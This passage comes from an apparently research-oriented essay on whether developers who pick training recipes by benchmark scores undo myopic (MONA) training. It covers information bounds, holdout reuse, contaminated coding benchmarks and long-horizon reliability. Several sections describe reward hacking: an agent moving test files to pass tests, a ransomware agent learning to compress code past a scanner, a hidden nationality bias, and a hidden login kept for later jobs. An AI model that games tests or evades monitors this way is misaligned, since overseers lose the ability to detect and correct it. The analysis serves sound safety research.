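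A classifier can also learn to predict hacking only if someone can label examples of it. MONA is meant for the hardest part of the problem, where the overseer may not recognise a hack, so a longer training run with these classifiers still wouldn't show what happens when the overseer misses one.

### Three ways to revise a reward

Farquhar and colleagues designed their scale for overseers who score actions, and their experiments don't test it on developers who revise rewards between training runs. The results that influence a developer come from earlier models, and they affect the next model only through the training recipe. Still, three common habits seem to fall at different points on the scale.

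An engineer can base a reward on prior judgement. For example, she might tell the evaluator to approve of reproducing a fault before editing the code because she thinks this is good practice. Her opinion comes from past experience, not from the new agent's results. This method is close to the first two on the scale, and it stays there as long as she doesn't change the instruction after seeing the benchmark score.

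**Adjusting a reward after reading failures.** A developer reads failed attempts, as Huawei's team did, and then tells the evaluator to approve of clarifying questions. Strict MONA would not allow results to affect the reward for an individual action in this way. But the developer also had to find an explanation for the failures and judge that asking questions is good. That makes this practice safer than rewarding whatever preceded success, and it probably belongs somewhere between the second and fourth methods. Its weakness is that the developer reads only failed attempts, and so won't see a successful hack that the grader counted as a solved task.

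**Searching reward weights for the best benchmark score.** Suppose the evaluator rates each action on several qualities, and the reward is a weighted sum of the ratings:

$$r_w(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + w_m f_m(s,a)$$

The developer trains models with many sets of weights and keeps the set that scores best. This is closest to the fifth and sixth methods, because the agent's results determine the reward and nobody has to understand why one set works better.

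In a hypothetical example, an agent's actions are rated on two qualities, checking assumptions and keeping the configuration tidy. Inspecting the faulty loop rates 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, while moving the test files to a temporary folder rates 0.1 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, inspecting the loop earns 0.62 and moving the files earns 0.34. With the weights reversed, they earn 0.38 and 0.66. If saving the export in the same folder also counts as tidy, the reversed weights could produce an agent that passes more tests by cheating. The search would then select those weights, although nobody approved of tampering.

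The search is still more limited than ordinary reinforcement learning. With positive weights, the redirect can't get a higher reward than the inspection unless the redirect rates higher on at least one quality. With two broad qualities, results can change how much each of people's existing judgements counts, but can't add new judgements. With thousands of narrow qualities, results could come close to determining the reward for each action.

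One way to place a developer on the scale is to ask what they would have done if the benchmark results had been different. Results did not determine the reward if the developer would have written the same instructions anyway, but they did if the developer would have used different weights because a different candidate scored best. A developer who reads failures to find problems to fix falls in between, because they would have noticed different problems if the failures had been different, but would still have rejected some of the possible fixes.

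### Repairing the reward after a hack

Most developers deal with reward hacking by patching. When they notice bad behaviour, they change the reward so that training no longer encourages it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this reasonable for current systems. It works if people can tell when an attempt went wrong, fix the reward without ruining the agent, switch the agent off and replace it, and do all of this before serious harm occurs.

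They give the example of an agent trained to make money using a computer. It discovers it can send phishing emails containing ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. Nobody expected this, but a basic scanner on outgoing code catches it, and the developers can change the reward. If they penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm and continue ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The penalty would then have made the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

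When developers patch a hack in ordinary reinforcement learning, any other hack that earns a high reward can replace it. They keep patching until they no longer see any hacks, which may mean that none are left or that the remaining ones are well hidden. MONA trains a myopic agent, which isn't rewarded for discovering that compressing the code gets it past a later scan. The agent is rewarded for compressing the code only if compression looks useful to the overseer at the time. Patching the approval reward therefore doesn't create the same pressure to find another hack.

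Developers can bring some of that pressure back by using a benchmark to decide which patches to keep. Suppose someone notices that the instructions favour brief tests and tells the evaluator to require thorough ones. The benchmark score falls from 80% to 60%, although the agent is just as good at repairing programs. A developer who trusts the benchmark would conclude that the patch had made the agent worse and would undo it.

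Such a loop favours hidden hacks. Developers remove the hacks they can see, even when that lowers the score, but they have no reason to remove one that looks like competence. If it raises the score, they have a reason to keep the recipe that produced it. Patching alone doesn't cause this, because a team that fixes every problem it finds, whatever happens to the score, removes visible hacks without favouring hidden ones.

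### An experiment with developers in the loop

Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath ran an experiment in which human developers repeatedly revise a myopic learner's training in response to its results. The frozen-model experiment shows that reward hacking can return when results determine the approval for individual actions, but not whether it would return when a developer sees a benchmark score and rewrites a page of instructions. Lindner also told AXRP that the programming environment isn't how anyone would build a coding agent, and that the project didn't produce the realistic demonstrations the team had hoped for.

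The loan task would be a good place to start, because researchers can measure the hidden hack by switching the applicant's nationality. Several teams of developers would each write instructions for an evaluator that scores the summaries. The researchers would train a fresh model with MONA, using those instructions, and run it on a benchmark of new applications with the same bias in the labels. The teams would revise their instructions and repeat this for perhaps ten rounds. Each team would work under one of four conditions:

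- It revises the instructions without seeing any results.
- It reads failed attempts but doesn't see scores.
- It sees only scores and keeps the instructions with the highest one.
- It sees scores that the researchers have shuffled between versions.

The shuffled scores would show how much change comes from repeated revision alone. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would show how extreme the hack can get. The researchers would test every model by switching nationalities but keep the results from the teams, who might otherwise optimize for the test.

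If the first view is right, teams that see real scores should produce models whose decisions depend on nationality and that average more than 0.4, even though no training update rewards a summary based on the result of a loan decision. If choosing among recipes is too weak to matter, their models should stay near 0.4 and make the same decisions when nationality changes. If the third view is right, decisions should depend on nationality least when teams see no results, more when they read failures, and most when they select by score.

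Ten rounds might not be enough to find a hack that reinforcement learning finds over many updates. The researchers could add a condition where a program tries hundreds of sets of instructions. If the program's models used nationality and the others didn't, that would suggest that the danger depends on how many sets a developer can try. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on tasks with dozens of steps. A loan application has only two, and a developer who can read both in full has a much better chance of noticing what the summary does.

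## How much benchmark results shape a model, and how that can be limited

The three views differ partly on how strong a search the development loop is. If very little information passes from benchmark results into the next recipe, choosing among recipes can't achieve much of what outcome training does, even if the two are similar in principle.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. When a developer trains $N$ recipes and keeps the one with the highest score, there are $N$ possible winners, so the choice carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Keeping the best of 8 carries at most 3 bits. A developer who does this for 40 rounds, starting each round from the last winner, gets at most

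$$40 \times \log_2 8 = 120 \text{ bits}$$

Reinforcement learning can get at most a million bits of information from a million pass-or-fail attempts. The real figure is lower because an attempt provides a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If a model passes one time in eight, each attempt provides about 0.54 bits. Even then, the two methods differ several thousandfold in how much information they use.

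*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how the number of bits of feedback can be used to bound overfitting, which here means fitting the particular tasks in a test. If all the feedback an analyst has received fits into $k$ bits, it can lead to at most $2^k$ different next steps. Suppose the test has a probability $\beta$ of misleading the analyst about any recipe chosen in advance. For a recipe chosen after $k$ bits of feedback, that probability is at most $2^k \beta$. With 3 bits and a $\beta$ of 0.1%, the bound is 0.8%. With 120 bits and the same $\beta$, the multiplier is about $10^{36}$, so the bound is far above 1 and therefore useless.

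The limit on habits comes from the same multiplier, since picking one of twelve finished models takes about 3.6 bits and $2^{3.6}$ is about 12. Forty rounds of best-of-8 take 120 bits, so a habit could in principle become about $10^{36}$ times as likely as if the developer had picked every winner at random. Although 120 bits is tiny compared with a million, it is far too many for the limit to rule out any habit.

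The figure of 120 bits is also based on the developer learning only which recipe won. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, the exact scores of all eight models over 40 rounds contain up to about 2,900 bits, and the lists of which tasks each model passed contain up to 160,000. Transcripts contain far more, including details like the misplaced hotel, which Huawei's team could not have learned about from any score. However, this information reaches the next model only through changes to the recipe. A developer who only rewrites a page of instructions for an evaluator can pass on a few thousand bits, since English text carries roughly one bit per letter. A team that builds hundreds of new tasks from its model's failures can pass on much more.

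A few bits can also determine what a model learns over a whole training run. In the example of the two sets of instructions, the benchmark supplied only one bit by showing that the model trained to write brief tests scored higher. The evaluator then applied the winning instructions to every step of the next run. One bit was enough because the instructions already described brief tests, but it could only select between options that somebody had already supplied.

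The bit count is therefore a better limit on how closely a recipe can fit particular test tasks than on how much the choice of recipe can change a model's behaviour.

### Choosing the luckiest recipe

Some of the information in a benchmark score is luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 recipes on 100 tasks, and every recipe produces a model with a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is

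$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will look about 9 points better than it is. The developer sees a score of 59% and would see about 50% on new tasks. With 1,000 tasks the exaggeration would be about 3 points. The calculation assumes that the models' luck is independent. Models trained on similar recipes tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which makes the differences between them smaller.

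Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, apply it to developers who keep the candidate with the highest score. They write the score of a candidate $x$ on a set of tasks $Q$ as

$$\hat{U}_Q(x) = U(x) + \varepsilon_x$$

where $U(x)$ is how well the candidate does on tasks of that kind in general and $\varepsilon_x$ is the error from testing it on these particular tasks. Choosing the highest $\hat{U}_Q$ favours candidates with a high $U$, but also candidates with a high $\varepsilon$.

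The more the recipes truly differ, the more of the apparent gain is real. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 recipes vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the noise. The winner will then score about 13 points above average, and about half of that will be a real improvement. Noise makes the search less effective, but the developer still ends up with a model that is better at the tasks.

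Chen and colleagues' experiments show both effects, though they tuned the scaffold around a model (the program that handles its prompts, tools and memory) rather than a training recipe. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the scaffold while the model's weights stayed fixed. At the end, the researchers kept the scaffold that scored best on a small set of search tasks and ran it on held-out tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in the plain version of this loop.

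| Benchmark | Search tasks | Search score, before and after | Held-out tasks | Held-out score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (memory of long chats) | 100 | 16.0 → 59.0 | 400 | 14.8 → 53.3 |
| LoCoMo (memory of long chats) | 80 | 28.8 → 41.2 | 1,449 | 29.5 → 37.5 |
| GAIA (questions needing tools) | 40 | 40.0 → 42.5 | 99 | 28.3 → 34.3 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 45 | 60.0 → 80.0 | 372 | 69.4 → 76.6 |
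| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 20 | 45.0 → 52.5 | 66 | 47.7 → 47.0 |

Nearly all of the 43-point gain on LongMemEval carried over to new tasks, compared with about a third of the gain on AppWorld. The Terminal-Bench search used only 20 tasks, with two attempts at each. The winning scaffold passed three more of those 40 attempts than the original, but one fewer of the 132 attempts on held-out tasks. The held-out scores for the two memory benchmarks are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the best of three finalists.

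Held-out tasks don't expose every kind of overfitting. In Chen and colleagues' GAIA experiment, the plain loop had fitted its scaffold to the model used during the search. When they substituted a different model, that scaffold scored 11 points below the original scaffold at the new model's highest effort setting.

### What happens when people reuse a test

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures reward hacking by agents, lists three ways information about a test can reach a model: training and test examples share a source, they are near-duplicates, or developers repeatedly query the same held-out set. A development loop leaks information in the third way even when no test task enters the training data.

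The longest record of what happens when researchers keep reusing a benchmark comes from image classification, where they developed and compared classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

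Repeated tuning on the old images seems like the obvious cause, but the researchers considered three. They split the difference between a classifier's error on the old test, $L_S$, and on the new one, $L_{S'}$:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates the classifier would have on unlimited supplies of images like those in the old and new tests. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning on the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The third is due to chance and is about one percentage point with 10,000 new ImageNet images.

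If tuning were to blame, later classifiers should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, since they came after more rounds of it. They lost less. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.69 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth 1.11. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and when the researchers used only the easiest new ImageNet images, they recovered the old accuracies almost exactly. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptivity was an unlikely explanation. A smaller retest of CIFAR-10 by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had pointed the same way.

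Teams on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, use a test more heavily. The site scores submissions on a public part of the test data during a contest and on a private part at the end. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The top submissions did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because people use the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best, and so ignore most of the noise.

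This history suggests that a development loop can make real progress, because ten years of choosing classifiers by test score produced ones that were better on images nobody had tuned on. It gives less reason to trust the accuracy of agentic scores, because the image tests had thousands of examples, while a benchmark of long tasks may have a hundred. Developers of agents also read transcripts and build training tasks that resemble the test.

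Public rankings of chatbots look worse. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own question, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, though choosing one of 27 takes fewer than five bits of information.

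Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard to see how much luck could affect the rating. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20, so the difference was well within chance, but a company could still have published the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The votes were also on chat answers rather than long tasks, so this is evidence about selection by score in general.

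### Memorised answers, familiar formats and real skill

A model can score higher because it has memorised answers, practised the kind of question in the test, or become more capable in general. Only the last would make it better at long tasks that don't resemble the benchmark.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. For the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems. When the researchers gave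 this practice only to older models, they recreated an advantage of about the same size.

They call the cause "training on the test task", and they don't consider it cheating. It includes adding practice questions to the training data and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. Choosing the mixture this way uses benchmark results to guide development, but it doesn't involve a reward.

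Results on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, help to rule out memorised answers as the main explanation. Newer models had no special advantage on the usual form of these tests, in which a model completes a text. They did have an advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject.

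Singh and colleagues found something similar for chat. As they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

If agents follow this pattern, some of the gain from tuning toward a benchmark will be familiarity with its tools, style of instructions and grader. A development loop steered by long tasks would then not necessarily produce general long-horizon ability. The gains would still be real. A model that has practiced a 200-step command-line repair may be better at other 200-step command-line jobs, and many of the jobs companies want done are of that kind.

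Developers can check for copied test tasks more easily than for this kind of familiarity. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can keep a model from learning the answer to a test item, but it doesn't stop a developer from trying several mixtures of tasks that pass the check and keeping the one that leads to the best Terminal-Bench score.

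Two audits by OpenAI show that scores on long coding tasks can be a poor measure of coding ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning the benchmark, which OpenAI helped create. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs. The problems also come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human repair for at least some of them.

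These faults reinforce each other. If a test requires details that the task description doesn't mention, a capable programmer will usually fail it, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass. Among models that already solve most of the sound problems, a developer who picks the one with the highest score may be picking the one that remembers the most fixes. Remembering a fix doesn't require planning over hundreds of steps, so this kind of selection wouldn't support the worry about long-horizon optimization.

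OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, which used failed attempts and other records to flag suspicious tasks and found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's tasks. Some tests passed only code written in one particular way. If that share is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the faulty tasks, even if it solved every sound one. It may have passed them by luck, from memory, or because the faults didn't affect its solutions. The 57-point rise is too large to come from faulty tasks alone, so much of it probably reflects real improvement in coding. But differences of a few points at the top are a poor basis for choosing between training recipes.

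### Limits that make scores more accurate

The simplest protection is a held-out test. A developer chooses a recipe using one set of tasks, then runs the winner once on tasks that played no part in the choice. In the example with 20 equally good recipes, the winner's score would fall from 59% to about 50%, showing the developer that the search had not found a better recipe.

This works only once per set of tasks, because a developer who rejects the winner for its held-out score and tries again has started to select on the held-out test. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, replacing the tasks with 100 new ones for each of 40 rounds would cost between $800,000 and $8 million.

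Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout so that one set of tasks can be used for longer. The developer has free access to an open set but can query a locked set only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the locked score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

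Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 70% on the open set. If it scores 68% on the locked set, the developer learns only that the two scores agree. If it scores 58%, the developer sees an approximate score, such as 57% or 59%, and uses up part of the budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold so the developer can't work out the locked score by testing many models close to the limit. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the locked set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting as a serious restriction, and proposes exploring with other data first, then using a holdout to confirm a hypothesis before publication.

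Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data. With an ordinary holdout, they built a classifier from 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets. It was over 63% accurate on both, because they had used the holdout to choose the features. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

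The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for public leaderboards, uses a simpler rule. It publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed margin $\eta$, only if the score beats the previous best by at least $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 60%, it returns 60% for a model that scores 63%, and 65% for one that scores 67%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the published score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, however many models people submit. This limits how much anyone can learn about the test.

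For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, and with a suitable margin, the error of the published best score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt show that a competitor can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ on Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard by submitting many sets of random guesses, keeping those that score at least half right, and taking a majority vote among them. The result looks better than chance on the public data but is no better than chance on other data. With 10,000 test examples, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies this error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12%.

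The guarantee is weak for small benchmarks. Ignoring a constant factor, the expression above is about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 100 tasks and 40 submissions, and about 0.11 with 10,000 tasks. Blum and Hardt also prove that any method's worst-case error is at least of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so a better rule can't fully make up for a shortage of tasks. Their practical version sets the margin from the variation between two models' results, so that it publishes only improvements larger than about one standard error. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if several teams share a test and each has its own Ladder, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of teams.

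Fresh tests, Thresholdout and the Ladder all reduce overfitting, but a developer using them can still select for success on long tasks. If a recipe really raises the success rate on 300-step jobs from 60% to 70%, the improvement will show up under all three. They could even strengthen selection for long-horizon success, because the developer would waste fewer rounds on recipes that scored well by luck. An accurate benchmark may therefore be worse than a noisy one for someone worried about what else comes with that success.

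### Limits on the search itself

A cap on evaluations restricts both kinds of selection. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena limit the number of private versions a company can test at once, for example to three, and that it permanently publish every score. Choosing among three versions conveys at most 1.6 bits of information. A company could still release its highest-scoring version, but outsiders could see how many versions it had tested and correct for the luck in the top score.

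For a developer who has adopted short-horizon training, a cap would have to cover every test of long tasks, including private ones. Otherwise the developer could build a close copy of the benchmark, tune against it without limit, and submit only the finished model. The cap would also have to count transcripts, because one model's failures on 500 long tasks can suggest more changes than the scores of ten models.

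A pass threshold weakens selection in a different way. The developer decides in advance that a success rate of, say, 60% is good enough, and releases the first model that reaches it. Let $p$ be the share of models that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model has a given habit is

$$P(\text{habit} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{habit}) \, P(\text{habit})}{p} \leq \frac{P(\text{habit})}{p}$$

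If half of all models pass a threshold, choosing one that passes can at most double the frequency of any habit, whereas choosing the best of 20 models can multiply it by up to 20. The developer in MacDermott's example also stopped at the first model that passed, which is one reason the selection was mild. A threshold also limits overfitting, because a developer whose model has passed gains nothing from a slightly higher score. But if only 1% of models can pass, selection can make a habit up to 100 times as frequent. And if a company raises the threshold with every release to match its competitors, it will end up looking for the highest score it can get.

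Dwork and colleagues' program SparseValidate combines thresholds with a cap. It answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy there is too low. It caps the total number of questions and, more tightly, the number of answers that signal a problem. With 20 questions and at most two signals, only 211 sequences of answers are possible, so they carry less than 8 bits of information, compared with up to 20 without the cap on signals. This lets the developer run many routine checks while limiting how many failures they can learn from.

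Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring developers to justify changes in writing before testing them strengthens the search rather than weakens it. In their full method, the coding agent had to keep a written record of what it believed was going wrong, and to predict in writing which tasks each edit would help before anyone ran it. In one case on GAIA, the agent predicted that answering from a summary of the evidence would help with long histories. The edit fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary replaced some answers that were already correct. The agent then restricted the summary to cases with no usable answer, and the search score rose from 45.0% to 57.5%.

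The final scaffold from the loop with these written predictions scored higher than the plain loop's on all five sets of search tasks and all five held-out sets. The held-out advantage ranged from about 2 points on Terminal-Bench, or three more successful attempts out of 132, to 15 points on GAIA. The researchers ran each version only once per benchmark. When they repeated a shorter search on LongMemEval three times, the average search scores were 46.7% with predictions and 43.0% without, but single runs of the same method differed by 11 to 13 points. So the advantage is uncertain, but there is no sign that writing predictions weakened the search.

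The predictions help prevent lucky score changes from being counted as evidence. On Terminal-Bench, the score changed after one edit, but the transcripts contained no sign that the new mechanism had run. The agent recorded the experiment as void and didn't count it as support for the belief. However, the researchers chose the final scaffold by its search score, so it didn't need a good explanation to be selected. To limit selection for long-horizon success, a company would need the stricter rule under which reviewers can reject a change regardless of its effect on the score.

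The most direct way to limit the influence of benchmark results is to keep long-task results away from the people who choose recipes. They could compare recipes on short tasks, or by the evaluator's scores for single steps, and someone else could run the long benchmark once before release and report only whether the model passed. If it failed, the developers would still learn that something had to change, but not what. This would slow progress. Singhal and colleagues looked for a substitute for agentic benchmarks and failed to find one, which suggests that a developer who gave up those results would often have to choose between recipes without knowing which one makes a better agent.

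## What success on long tasks shows about what a model has learned

A developer who keeps choosing training recipes by their long-task results may eventually have a model that finishes 300-step jobs. The developer couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model just makes very few mistakes or has come to care about what happens after the job ends.

The agent assigned to repair the export bug completes the task if the bug is gone at the end. It plans within the task if it does something now to help with a later step, such as copying the original file at step 4 in case an edit at step 30 goes wrong. It has a long-term aim if it works towards results that come after the task and can't affect its score, such as by leaving itself a hidden login that would help with next month's jobs. A chess program plans many moves ahead within a game, but it doesn't choose moves for their effect on later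 games.

A model can carry out a multi-step reward hack without any aim beyond the task, because the hack is rewarded when the tests run, but it would need such an aim to work against its developers for months. This difference matters for the proposal to restrict training to short horizons. Benchmarks measure only task completion, so anyone worried about either behavior has to infer it.

### How far reliable steps go

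Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps don't affect one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then gets through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the task length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

For half of all attempts to survive, $s$ is 0.5. The table shows how quickly the length grows as the last few errors disappear.

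| Success rate per step | Steps that half of attempts survive | Success rate on 200-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 98% |

At these rates, halving the errors doubles the length of task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain a trend found by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The length of software task that leading models complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. To keep that up, single-step accuracy would need to rise only from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, so progress would seem to have nearly stopped on tests of single steps.

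A long benchmark magnifies small differences between training recipes in the same way. A recipe that raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% adds half a point to the score on single-step tests but 23 points on 200-step tasks. A developer who picks the recipe with the best long-task score may therefore be selecting mostly for fewer mistakes per step. Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks at an average of about 219 turns, which under these assumptions implies a success rate of about 99.2% per turn. Raising that rate to 99.9% would bring the completion rate to about 80% without any change in the model's goals.

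### When steps stop being independent

To see whether language models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for −40, the correct totals after "apple" and then "chair" would be 12 and −28. Because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, the model only had to carry out the steps.

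The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy on each turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed above 50% for more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

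Accuracy fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant success rate. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record caused some of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more with each increase in errors. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

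Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models try to get the answer right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The setup also removed the models' earlier reasoning from view, which the researchers suggest may have helped. Deleting old turns helped the other models too, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

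Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. With a target of 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. These are models from 2025, and addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order. Still, GPT-5 could succeed over thousands of steps on a task that involves no planning and no later result to pursue.

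Steps can also depend on each other in a helpful way, because later steps can repair earlier mistakes. If an agent slips on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten slips before they do harm, it fails on 0.1% of steps and has a 50% chance of lasting 693 steps instead of 69. An evaluator could teach an agent to catch its mistakes by approving whenever it runs the tests after an edit, without considering how the whole job turns out. The running-sum experiment doesn't measure this kind of repair, since it counts an attempt as failed after one wrong total.

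Self-conditioning is a problem for a developer who can use only short training episodes. Episodes that begin with a clean record don't prepare a model for step 150 of a job in which it has already made four mistakes. The developer could start some episodes partway through flawed attempts and have the evaluator reward only the next step. That might make the model more reliable on long jobs while keeping the training horizon short, though the final results of those attempts would have some influence on training if the developer used them to pick the starting points.

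The experiment shows that a model can succeed on a long task without planning. But an agent that finishes a 300-step software repair may still have planned, because nobody gave it a list of the right steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, which offer many possible actions and often several workable plans. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA and a simulated shopping site.

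### Skills that carry over to other jobs

If training in one workplace makes an agent better at unrelated jobs, the agent must have learned something general. That could be a general drive to get results or a set of good working habits. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, a Surge AI paper about a training environment the company built.

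Corecraft simulates the customer support department of a computer parts shop. It has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, in a single pass through 1,000 tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop. After each attempt, a second language model checked the final response against criteria written by experts, such as whether it pointed out that a power supply was too weak for a graphics card. The reward was the fraction of criteria met.

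The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, across 32 applications.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| BFCL, single calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7 | 76.1 |
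| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The Toolathlon gain is the most informative because its tasks have little to do with computer parts and typically take 20 turns or more. The researchers ran each version of the model three times. Before training, the model solved 32 tasks at least once and 10 all three times. After training, it solved 38 at least once and 19 all three times. Among the tasks it solved at least once, the share it solved every time rose from 31% to 50%, so much of the improvement came from more consistently solving tasks it could already solve some of the time.

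The transcripts suggest that the model learned habits, some of which involve planning within a task. When asked to check whether the parts of a computer would fit together, the untrained model checked only some of them and made recommendations in the wrong sequence. The trained model looked up the order and the catalogue, found that the motherboard didn't fit the case, recommended a different case and then recalculated the price. It also became better at applying date ranges. On Toolathlon it averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking.

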